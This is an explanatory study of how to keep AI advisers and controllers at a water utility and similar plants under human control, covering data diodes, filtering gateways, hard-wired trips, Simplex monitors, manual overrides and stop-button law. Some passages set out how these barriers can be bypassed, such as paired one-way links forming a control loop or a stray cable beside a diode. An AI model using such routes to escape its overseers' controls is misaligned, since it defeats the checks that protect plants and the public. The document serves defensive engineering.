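The receiving proxy can detect from the serial numbers that a reading is missing, but it can't request another copy, so the sender has to transmit spare data in advance.

Suppose the utility adds pressure, flow and vibration sensors and sends 1,000,000 readings a day across the diode. If the link loses 1 in 10,000, then 100 readings are lost every day. The simplest remedy is to send each reading twice, so that it is lost only if both copies are. If the losses are independent, the chance of this is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million. The expected loss falls to an average of one reading every 100 days, but the traffic doubles.

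An error-correcting code gives similar protection with less traffic. In a simple version, the proxy sends ten readings and then an eleventh message containing their sum. If one reading goes missing, the receiver subtracts the other nine from the sum to recover it. This fails only when a second message from the same group is missing. If losses are independent, the utility would lose about one reading every ten days, with 10 per cent more traffic. Practical codes can restore several missing messages in each group.

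Both calculations assume that losses are independent, but real losses often come in bursts. Suppose the fibre is perfect but the receiving computer freezes once a day for 8.64 seconds, which is one ten-thousandth of a day. Readings arrive at about twelve a second, so the utility loses about 100 of them, the same as before. If the sender transmits the two copies of each reading back to back, the freeze destroys both, and the utility still loses about 100 readings a day, ten thousand times more than calculated. The sum does no better, because whole groups are lost together.

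Spacing out the copies solves this. If the second copy follows a minute after the first, a nine-second freeze can't destroy both. Readings recovered from the second copy arrive a minute late, which is harmless for a tank that takes hours to fill but could matter for a fault alarm. Neither method helps if the receiver is off all night, so the sending proxy should also keep a log that staff can replay.

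The extra traffic takes up almost none of this utility's bandwidth. At 100 bytes a reading, a million readings a day amount to about 9 kilobits a second, or about 19 if everything is sent twice. Larger plants have less spare bandwidth. In the fictional generator project that CISA and ASD's ACSC describe, the owner requires data collection to stay within 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. If a feed already used 45 per cent, sending everything twice would break that limit, whereas the ten-reading code would bring it to just under 50 per cent. The sender must also keep to a speed that the receiver can handle, because the receiver cannot signal it to slow down.

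### Which way the link points

A diode stops traffic in one direction only, so the protection depends on which way the owner installs it.

| Placement | Electronic path into the plant | Electronic path out of the plant | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant data out to the AI | None | Yes | Plant data may leak, and bad advice can return through the operator |
| AI output in to the plant | Yes | None | A wrong or malicious setting goes straight in |
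| Two opposed links | Yes | Yes | The AI, or an intruder, can act on the plant and watch the result |

The outward link is the natural choice for an AI that only advises. EPRI describes the same arrangement in power plants, where operational equipment sends data to a separate domain used for maintenance, monitoring and diagnosis. Unlike an AI behind an air gap, the utility's AI can also receive updates from its vendor over the internet and download its own weather forecasts. Because it sits outside the diode, none of this traffic touches the control network.

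An outward link does not keep the data it sends secret, however. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that measurements such as pressure and flow can reveal an organisation's activities. Such data is normally short-lived, but a model trained on it may retain traces of it for much longer. The utility could reduce this risk by sending hourly averages instead of raw readings, if the AI's forecasts are as good without the detail.

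An inward link suits an owner with the opposite priorities, such as a military that may need to bring public information into its network without letting secrets out. At the water utility, an inward link from the AI to the pump controller would be a control channel. The hardware wouldn't check the commands it carried, so it would pass on a stop level of fifty metres as well as one of five. An attacker on the AI's side couldn't see how the pumps responded, which makes a careful attack harder, but they may be able to flood a tank without that information. The utility could instead end the link at a separate screen with no connection to the controller, so that the AI could only advise. If the AI runs inside the isolated network, an inward link could also bring it weather forecasts, but the link wouldn't block false ones.

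Some buyers want an outward link for the readings and an inward one for the AI's settings. Each link is one-way, but together they form a control loop in which the AI can read the tank level, change the pump settings and read the level again. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains in its security manual that diodes require separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, which makes it much harder for an attacker to launch an attack and extract information through the same path. This helps, but less than having no inward path, because an intruder who controls both proxies on the AI's side has a way in and a way out. The safety of the pumps then depends on the software that checks the incoming settings, and the utility would be wrong to tell its insurers that a diode prevents the AI from operating the pumps.

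### Pushing data out

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" without "persistent inbound access" (a standing ability to connect to the control network), but they don't insist on diodes.

In a pull design, the AI server holds a login to the plant's database and connects whenever it needs data. A thief who steals the login can connect too, and may be able to reach more than the database. In a push design, a computer on the control network starts every connection and sends the readings on a schedule, so the AI has no login to steal. In a brokered design, the readings go to an intermediate server, called the broker, and the AI collects them from there.

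For data bound for business networks, the agencies also recommend one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers, which store data temporarily before it moves on. The utility could use a staging buffer to record which readings left the plant each day and to hold back anything that should not be in the file, such as a network diagram.

A push protects less than a diode. If the control network pushes readings over TCP, the AI server's acknowledgements still come back along the same cable, and a firewall has to tell them apart from an attack. The firewall is a software barrier, so it has the weaknesses of logical separation. But a push works with ordinary protocols, and a utility can often set it up with a firewall it already owns. If a utility lets an AI vendor log in to its database, switching to a push is probably the most useful first step. The utility can add a diode later without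 changing the direction of the data flow.

### Filtering what goes in

Some systems need to receive data from outside, which an outward diode doesn't allow. A cross-domain solution can inspect incoming messages and let selected ones through.

If the water utility wanted to accept the AI's settings electronically, it could configure such a gateway to accept only messages containing exactly two numbers: a start level between 2.5 and 3.5 metres and a stop level between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. The gateway would accept at most one change a day and discard everything else, including a valid pair of numbers with a program attached. This would block the fifty-metre setting but not a start level of 2.5 metres on the hottest day of the year, because that level is within the permitted range.

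A diode's guarantee is simpler than a filter's and easier to check. An inspector can confirm that a box contains no return transmitter, but to trust a filter she has to trust the rules, the program that applies them and everyone who can change either. The most elaborate filters run complicated software that needs highly skilled staff. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that operators consider a cross-domain solution when they can't completely isolate their vital systems. Designers can also combine the two, using a diode to fix the direction of the data and a filter to check its contents.

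### One-way links in nuclear plants

Michele Sampson, who led the NRC's review, reports in *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021) that every operating US power reactor had committed to a one-way hardware device between its protected networks and any external network. These commitments do not prove that each device works as intended, but they are more than statements of intent because plants must maintain security plans approved by the NRC.

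The legal requirement is looser than Vaughan's account suggests. A 2009 regulation requires plants to protect the digital systems that serve safety, security and emergency preparedness, but does not specify how. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable method. The NRC published Revision 1 of the guide on 3 February 2023, according to *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* (Gavrilas, 2023). The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) lists that revision among the guides that plants typically use.

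The guide's scheme, as set out in the NRC's *DG-5061, Revision 1* (the February 2022 draft of that revision), has five levels of defence. They are numbered in the opposite direction to the Purdue model, so Level 4 is the best protected and holds the safety and security equipment. The draft's rule is that "Only one-way data flow is allowed from Level 4 to Level 3", and the same applies between Level 3 and Level 2. Hardware is the preferred way to enforce this, with the transmitter at the more secure level and the receiver at the less secure one.

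If the water utility copied this scheme, it might put the pump controller and level sensor at Level 4, the database of past readings at Level 3 and the AI at Level 2. A tank reading would pass through two diodes to reach the AI, and the AI's recommendation would have no electronic route back to the pump controller.

The draft makes an exception for equipment at a lower level to start communication with critical equipment at a higher one if the plant provides a full justification and a security risk analysis. The original 2010 guide prohibited this, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers to its chairman. Such communication can't pass through an outward diode, so a plant that allowed it would need a second path with its own protection.

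The advisers asked the NRC to go further and ensure, while reviewing a reactor's design, that any link from a more safety-significant system to a less significant one used one-way hardware. They argued that security software protects only against known attacks. They also considered it poorly suited to plant control systems, because it could disrupt critical functions and would need constant updates, each of which might introduce malicious code. They cited a widely used firewall product that turned out to contain a backdoor. They also objected to the NRC waiting to review cyber security until a plant applies for its operating licence, when the manufacturer may already be installing the network and changing it could cause delay and extra cost. The designers of two reactors, NuScale and the APR-1400, had already adopted the one-way approach.

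Sampson's team rejected a mandate because it found no gap in the existing rules and concluded that prescribing hardware would add a burden without improving protection. This is persuasive for existing plants, which had all made the commitment anyway, but less so for new designs. The commitments concern the boundary between the plant and the outside world, while the advisers were also worried about links between systems inside the plant. And a later licensing review doesn't remove the cost of correcting a finished design.

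The team's other objection matters more for AI. The team compared one-way hardware to a security fence and said it suits plants where all the protected functions are on site, but may not suit advanced reactors that their owners want to run remotely or autonomously. A remote operator has to send commands into the plant, and an outward diode would block them whether they came from a person or an AI. Requiring diodes would therefore prevent remote control, and the NRC's staff did not want a cyber security rule to do that.

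The 2023 revision took the milder option. According to Gavrilas, it refers designers to a companion guide on computers in safety systems and discusses how design features could meet the security requirements. The NRC has since issued a separate guide, *Regulatory Guide 5.96, Revision 0* (2026), for plants licensed under its newer Part 53 rules.

### Routes around a diode

The NRC does not consider a diode sufficient. In the 2022 draft, it warns that an attacker can get around one through portable media, wireless connections, the supply chain or physical access to the equipment. It counts equipment behind a diode or an air gap as indirectly connected to other systems. It suggests starting at the protected device and following every cable to its end. At the water utility, this check would reveal a network cable that somebody had plugged in beside the diode to get a printer working, which would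 defeat the one-way protection.

The pump controller and the sending proxy will also occasionally need software updates, which an outward diode can't deliver. The draft allows updates by another route if the plant makes sure that they contain no known malicious code and that nobody has altered them on the way.

A diode can still be useful when the utility has disconnected everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that diodes and cross-domain solutions may keep some data flowing during a long isolation. The billing office could still receive pumped volumes without anyone copying them onto paper, and the AI could still receive tank levels. The utility would have to buy, install and test the diode beforehand.

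None of this protects the AI from false data. Suppose the meter on the pipe to the town reads 20 per cent low. The false readings cross the diode in the permitted direction, with valid checksums and no gaps in their serial numbers. The AI therefore underestimates the town's demand and recommends a start level of 2.5 metres instead of three.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI's inputs and outputs and using statistical checks to flag unusual results. Those checks might catch a sudden change in the recommendations but miss a meter that drifts over several months. Comparing the meter with other instruments would work better. If the pumps deliver five million litres in a day and the tank ends at the level where it started, about five million litres must have left it. A meter that shows four million is faulty, unless the tank is leaking. Without that comparison, the operator may well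 type in the 2.5 metres herself.

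## Manual overrides and independent safety systems

An air gap and a data diode cannot stop an operator from typing a bad setting into her own screen. If she does, whether a tank overflows depends on the equipment around the pumps and on what she can still do by hand.

People use "override" for several things. Stopping a machine means cutting its power or ordering it to halt. Taking it over means replacing the automation's commands with a person's while the machine keeps running. An independent safety system is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state regardless of commands from the main controls, even if no one has noticed a problem.

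Stopping the AI does not stop the machine. If the water utility switches off its AI server, the pump controller keeps the last settings it received, including any bad ones. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want operators to plan for the ways an AI system can fail, and to include in their safety procedures how to bypass or replace it.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as a person's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing a machine until people can trust its performance. A manual override gives direct control, while a safety system gives mostly indirect control, because an engineer decides in advance what it will do and it works without anyone present.

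### Buttons, switches and trips

An emergency stop is usually a red button in a circuit that must carry current for the machine to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut wire, the most common fault, also breaks it, so the fault stops the machine instead of disabling the button. The button stays down until someone releases it, and releasing it does not restart the machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. A large pump may need the controlled halt, because an abrupt stop can send a damaging pressure wave down the pipe.

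A stop button drawn on a screen is much less reliable because it sends a message that software at the other end has to receive and act on. If that software has frozen, or an intruder has changed it, nothing happens.

Many pumps also have a physical switch with three positions: Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto, the controller starts and stops the pump. In Hand, the pump runs until somebody turns the switch again. The switch lets the operator take control from both the AI and the controller, but she then has to watch the level. Some industrial controllers also have a key switch, which must be in the "program" position before anyone can change the controller's software.

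A trip is a device that acts automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. In a hard-wired trip, the sensor operates a relay, an electrically driven switch, with no software in between. Nuclear weapons contain safety devices with a similar purpose.

Showing how engineers set a trip requires a tank that fills faster than the one on the hill. Suppose the utility's two pumps draw their water from a small intake tank in the valley. The tank is about 2.5 metres across, and treated water enters through a valve at up to 100 litres a second, so the level can rise by 0.02 metres a second, or a metre in 50 seconds. That is too fast for anyone to retype settings, so the utility lets an AI move the valve directly. If the level rose above 5.0 metres, water would reach the electrical equipment.

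The trip needs 10 seconds to sense the level and close the valve. In that time the water may rise another 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 metres, so the trip must act at 5.0 − 0.2 = 4.8 metres. A float switch at that height cuts the power to the valve, and a spring closes it. Without power, the valve stays closed even if the AI keeps sending the command to open.

The calculation is valid only while its assumptions hold. If the engineer fits a valve that takes 30 seconds to close, because a sudden closure would damage the pipe, and sensing takes another 2 seconds, the margin grows to 0.64 metres and the trip has to act at 4.36 metres. If a contractor later adds a second inlet pipe and the water can rise at 0.03 metres a second, the original trip at 4.8 metres lets the level reach 5.1 metres and no longer protects the equipment, even though nobody has changed the trip.

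The float can also stick without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once in 50 years on average and the utility tests the float once a year. A stuck float will go undetected for about half a year on average, so the chance that the trip is out of action at any given moment is about 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 per cent. If the AI lets the level run too high once a year, the utility can expect about one flood a century. Monthly tests would cut that to about one in 1,200 years. A worse AI would let the level run too high more often, so floods would be more frequent even with the same trip and the same tests.

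### Keeping protection apart from control

That estimate assumes that the AI and the trip fail independently. If both read the same level sensor and its reading sticks at four metres, the AI leaves the valve open and the trip does not close it. The trip needs its own float, wiring and means of closing the valve.

The best-known version of this rule in US reactor law is Criterion 24 of the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which requires designers to separate a reactor's protection system from its control system. The protection system detects dangerous conditions and automatically starts the systems that deal with them, including the ones that shut the reactor down. The protection and control systems may share a component, but if that component or any single part of the control system fails, what remains must still meet every requirement for the protection system's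 reliability, redundancy and independence. Designers must also limit connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

The criterion therefore allows some wiring between protection and control. It does not mention AI, but it would heavily constrain an AI in the control system, because the designer would have to show that no failure of that AI could disable the protection.

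Neighbouring criteria require the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or somebody disconnects it. No single failure may disable it, and staff must be able to test it while the reactor runs. Designers often meet these requirements by installing several sensors and having the system act when enough of them agree. If the utility fitted three floats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being stuck, and wired the trip to act when any two agreed, the chance that at least two were stuck would be about 0.03 per cent. A single false signal would also no longer shut the valve.

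Silt could still foul all three floats at once. The NRC asks designers to guard against such shared causes by using different kinds of equipment or operating principles, as far as practical. Software is even more vulnerable to them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi point out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) that copying a program onto several computers and taking a majority vote does not protect against an error in the program's design. Three copies of the same AI model, fed the same readings, would probably make the same mistake.

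Outside the nuclear industry, the main reference is IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System*, a summary by a maker of industrial controls, lists what designers must do to treat the ordinary control system as not safety-related. They must assume that it fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, and show that its actual failure rate is no higher than the one they assumed. They must also identify every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure and keep the control system separate from the safety system. It is hard to list every way a trained model might go wrong, but the designer of the intake tank can avoid most of that work by assuming the worst case, that the AI may hold the valve fully open at any moment.

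Manufacturers also sell control and safety functions in one package, which saves money and training. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes products in which both functions share an engineering workstation, with access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety functions. In other products, both programs may run on the same processor. Only software keeps them apart, and the association notes that their independence is harder to demonstrate. If the utility installed its AI on such a processor, the barrier between the AI and the trip would be no better than a VLAN.

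Attackers can also compromise separate safety equipment. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the controllers of its safety system and loaded malicious software, later named Triton, that could have stopped the controllers from acting in an emergency. Someone had left the controllers' key switches in the "program" position. The intrusion was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. A float and a relay can't be reprogrammed, but a petrochemical plant uses programmable safety controllers because it has to monitor far more conditions than one water level.

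The nuclear rule may soon become more flexible. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without seeking an exemption. The summary of the proposal does not single out Criterion 24, but according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), reducing exemptions is a recurring theme of the package. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh wants the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The agency already asks less where the hazard is smaller. Its guidance on facilities that do not generate power starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating reactor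 protection from other subsystems.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A trip shuts the valve, and the pumps stay idle until somebody investigates. If the AI triggered the trip every week, the utility would soon remove either the AI or the trip. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a less disruptive limit that acts before the trip. A complex controller runs the process only as long as a simple, verified controller could still recover from whatever the complex one does next.

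*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, then quickly check whether the result is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the system always gives a correct answer, however bad the fast program is.

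Physical control is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution checks only whether the process would remain recoverable after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others.

At the intake tank, this could work as follows:

1. Every 5 seconds, the AI proposes a position for the inlet valve.
2. A small monitoring program assumes that the water will rise at its maximum rate until the next proposal, and that the simple controller will then need 10 seconds to close the valve.
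3. If the level would stay below 4.8 metres, where the hard-wired trip acts, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the simple controller closes the valve, and it keeps control until the level has fallen well below the limit.

The water can rise by 0.02 × (5 + 10) = 0.3 metres in that time, so the monitor rejects a command to open the valve fully once the level reaches 4.5 metres. It always accepts a command to close the valve. As long as the monitor and the simple controller both work, the level stays below 4.8 metres, so the trip should act only if one of them fails.

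Sha lists three conditions that engineers must prove for this to hold. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, the simple controller must always get to run in time, and it must work correctly despite any fault the designers have allowed for. An AI that shares a processor with the simple controller could break the second condition just by using up the computing time. Sha's group was working on putting the simple controller on a dedicated chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

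The guarantee covers only limits that somebody has written down. Sha and colleagues separate safety specifications, which rule out states that cause injury or damage, from performance specifications such as speed and accuracy. The AI at the intake tank could keep the level below 4.8 metres and still wear out the valve by opening and closing it every few seconds, or run the pumps dry by keeping too little water in the tank. The engineer can add a lower limit and a cap on valve movements, but only if she anticipates these problems.

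Another of Sha's examples involves a patient instead of complex software. After surgery, the patient may press a button for more morphine, and because nobody can verify the patient, the pump has to stay safe whatever he presses. The same reasoning applies to a person who passes on an AI's advice. A trip at 4.8 metres protects equally well against a bad command from the AI and a bad figure the operator typed in.

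Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler backup based on control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight in which the backup can keep it stable.

### AI at the controls

The US Air Force has tested AI pilots on a similar principle. Its X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that experimental software can fly. AI systems first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, one of them flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in a programme run by the research agency DARPA, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other.

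The F-16 kept its standard flight controls, and the AI's commands went through a separate computer. This computer monitored the flight and disengaged if the aircraft exceeded set limits, which returned control to the standard system and a safety pilot on board. The safety pilots could also switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, though DARPA ran the programme, and the flights took place under test rules with safety pilots whose main job was to watch the AI, while an operational crew would have other duties.

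Industrial examples involve slower machines. In 2022, the Japanese control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR reported that an AI had operated valves on a distillation column for 35 days without human intervention. The companies had first trained and checked the AI on a simulator. The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it for regular use in 2023.

In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling plant in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the best of those that met a list of safety constraints. The local control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the plant would return to its conventional rules. DeepMind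 reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. The engineers gave up some possible savings by deliberately confining the AI to a narrower range of operation than the plant allowed.

Both the aircraft and the cooling plant kept the older controller ready to resume. They resemble the intake tank with its simple controller in this way, and differ from a system that only the AI can run.

### When people had to take over

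On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, staff watched the cursor move while their own mouse did not respond. The attackers also damaged the software in devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely even after regaining control of their computers.

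Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers could not reach the manual controls because those controls did not depend on the network, and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. However, the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that an override can exist and work as designed without preventing a crash. The aircraft's MCAS function, which was conventional automatic software and not AI, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, it kept pushing the nose down. Two aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

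Pilots could disconnect MCAS with two switches between their seats. The day before the Indonesian aircraft crashed, a crew flying it used the switches, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too. But the switches cut all electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, including power to the pilots' own trim buttons, so the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. They could not turn it because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard on the tail. The flight data indicate that they then restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off.

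The crew could disconnect the automation, but they weren't strong enough to do its work by hand afterwards. They also had very little time, and a faulty sensor set off false warnings throughout the flight. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time both indicated a high nose, and never to push harder than the pilots could counteract with the control column. The last change probably matters most for overrides in general, because it limited the automation to what a person could undo.

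A water utility can check its own overrides in much the same way.

| What a person taking over needs | A test at the water utility |
|---|---|
| Authority | The night operator may leave AI mode without calling a manager, even if the electricity bill rises |
| Time | The tank stays within its limits for longer than she needs to reach the pump house |
| Strength | She can close the inlet valve by its handwheel against full water pressure |
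| Working instruments | A gauge on the tank shows the level without the AI, the controller or the network |
| Practice | She has run the pumps in Hand within the last few months |

The tank on the hill should pass the time test, since it takes hours to fill. The intake tank can't pass because its level rises from four metres to five in 50 seconds. No manual override could protect the equipment beside it in that time, so the utility has to rely on the trip. The tests also assume that the operator has already realised something is wrong.

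### Keeping the fallback in working order

Practice is the easiest of these conditions to lose. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them responsible for the rare emergencies that demand the most skill.

Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with various automatic systems turned off. Their hand flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small and the pilots were all highly trained professionals, so the result may not carry over to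 a water plant. If it does, the utility's operator would remember how to turn the switch to Hand but might have forgotten how long to run the pumps before a hot afternoon.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they list preserving those skills as one benefit of keeping people involved in decisions. The utility could switch off the AI for one shift a month and let the operator choose the settings, which would use a little more electricity. Rehearsing the three months of disconnected operation envisaged in Australia's guidance would serve the same purpose.

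The agencies' December 2025 guidance asks operators to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control and to set thresholds for using it, for example when the AI's output falls below a required standard of performance or safety. For a utility with two technicians, conventional automation is nearly always the better fallback, because the old fixed pump settings need nobody on duty. At the intake tank, the threshold might be three interventions by the simple controller in a day, after which the AI could stay disconnected until an engineer had found out why they happened.

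A threshold for returning to the old controller only helps if that controller still works. Someone has to maintain it, keep its sensors connected and update its settings when the town grows. An owner would hope to save these costs by buying an AI, and nothing goes wrong for years if they are cut. The guidance is voluntary, so regulators might not check whether this work is done.

### A stop button in law

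Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes these as components whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the infrastructure. An AI that moves the intake valve would probably qualify. The adviser that recommends cheap pumping hours is less clear, because its owner could argue that the pumps remain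 safe without it.

According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the EU AI Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Where relevant, it calls for built-in limits that the AI cannot override, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover authority and practice reasonably well, but Article 14 does not require the stop function to be hard-wired, so a button on a screen may satisfy it.

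The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A stop button is an effective safety measure only if the machine is safe when stopped. Critics argue that many of the most important machines are not, and they are right about a good number of them. An aircraft that stops flying falls, a data centre without cooling overheats, and a power grid whose generators all halt leaves hospitals running on batteries.

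Nuclear reactors still need cooling after they shut down. Once the control rods end the chain reaction, the fuel continues to produce heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. The NRC therefore requires that power supplies on and off the site be able to keep the core cooled after an accident, and that staff be able to shut the reactor down and keep it safe from outside the control room. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as intended. The tsunami then flooded the electrical equipment that the cooling systems needed, and all three cores melted.

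This is a reason to work out what the safe state is and what sustains it, and then to build separate equipment to reach it. A reactor is safe when it is shut down and cooled, the X-62A when it is flying level with a person at the controls, and a data centre when it is being cooled under the rules used before the AI. None of these states depends on the AI, so a person can stop the AI without stopping the machine.

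At the water utility, closing the inlet valve is safe for only a short time. If the pumps keep drawing 100 litres a second, they empty the intake tank from 4.8 metres in four minutes and then run dry, so a second trip has to stop them when the level is low. The town then uses the water in the hill tank, which gives the utility some hours to restart the pumps before households and the fire brigade run short. Closing the valve prevents a flood that would happen within seconds, and two technicians have some chance of preventing the shortage that would follow hours later.

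The objection is strongest where no simpler controller can do the job. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. They would allow full automation there if the system's design and safeguards assure its safety. They consider a simple human override inadequate in a crisis, partly because stress and information overload impair people's judgement just when the AI meets conditions outside its training. If an AI ran such a grid closer to its limits than any conventional controller could manage, switching off the AI might cause the blackout that the operator wanted to prevent.

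Sha's condition would rule out running the grid that way. The AI would have to stay within the range from which the conventional controller could recover, and the owner would have to leave some of the grid's capacity unused. At the intake tank, the equivalent unused capacity is the top half metre.

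## People carrying information between systems

Trips and backup controllers limit the harm from a wrong setting, but they don't deliver correct settings to the pumps. If an air gap or an outward diode separates the utility's AI from the pump controls, a person has to carry every setting across. This is easy with two numbers a day, but it gets harder as the number of settings grows and the process leaves less time for each.

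### The steps of a relay

Suppose the AI recommends that tomorrow the pumps start at 3.2 metres and stop at 4.8. The operator then has five things to do:

1. She reads the two figures on the AI's screen.
2. She works out what they mean, including which tank they are for and when they take effect.
3. She decides whether to use them.
4. She enters them on the control screen.
5. She confirms that the controller now holds the figures she intended.

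*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), lists almost the same functions (perceive, interpret, decide, act) and treats each as an opportunity for error. The operator may read 3.2 as 2.3, apply the figures to the wrong tank, accept bad advice, hit a neighbouring key, or check a screen that has not refreshed. One slide shows the phrase "Paris in the the spring", in which many readers overlook the second "the". People tend to read what they expect, so an operator who has typed 3.0 every day for a year may type it again when the screen shows 2.0.

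The third step determines whether anybody checks the advice. If the utility tells the operator to enter whatever the AI recommends, she only copies it, which adds delay and a chance of error, and bad advice reaches the pumps just as it would through a cable. Manual entry still keeps an intruder on the AI server out of the control network, whether or not she checks the advice.

An operator who may refuse the AI's figures is a different safeguard from one who only copies them, and one that takes more resources to provide. She needs something to compare the figures with, such as yesterday's demand and today's weather, enough time to compare them, and permission to keep the old settings without first persuading a manager. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators and engineers feed the recommendations of a passive AI system into the plant's existing change management process, the formal procedure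 for reviewing and approving alterations. This would suit advice to replace a bearing next month, but few plants could run the process many times a day. Even with time and permission to refuse, operators may trust the AI too readily.

### How often people copy wrongly

The best-known handbook estimates come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final edition, from 1983, puts the chance of misreading a short digital display at about 1 in 1,000 and an analogue meter at about 3 in 1,000. It assumes that a second person who checks routine work against written instructions will miss about one error in ten. Many of these figures rest partly on expert judgement. The NRC says that many conventional methods of human reliability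 analysis lacked a strong data basis, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

Medical researchers often measure typing errors by having two people enter the same form and comparing the results. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports on four study sites, each with more than a million values. Initial error rates ranged from 0.015 to 2.12 per cent across the sites, a roughly 140-fold difference. Because the sites belonged to the same project, this suggests that local conditions matter more than any general figure for human typing.

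In recordings of US air traffic control from the 1990s, pilots made errors in fewer than one in a hundred of the spoken instructions they repeated back. Pilots and controllers use a restricted vocabulary and practise it daily, so water utility staff may not do as well over the telephone.

Suppose the utility takes over neighbouring utilities and the AI advises on 25 tanks. It recommends a start and a stop level for each tank four times a day, for a total of 200 settings a day (25 × 2 × 4). If staff copy 0.3 per cent of them wrongly, they make an average of 0.6 errors a day. A check that catches 90 per cent of these errors leaves 0.06 a day, or about one every 17 days. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest rates from the West African sites.

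| Copying error rate | Wrong settings per day | Wrong settings left if a check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (best site) | 0.03 | One in about 333 days |
| 0.3% (assumed) | 0.6 | One in about 17 days |
| 2.12% (worst site) | 4.2 | One in about 2.4 days |

With the original single tank and two settings a day, the assumed rate results in one uncaught error about every four and a half years. Many errors will be harmless at either scale. Entering a start level of 3.21 metres instead of 3.20 makes no difference, but entering 2.30 could leave the fire brigade short of water.

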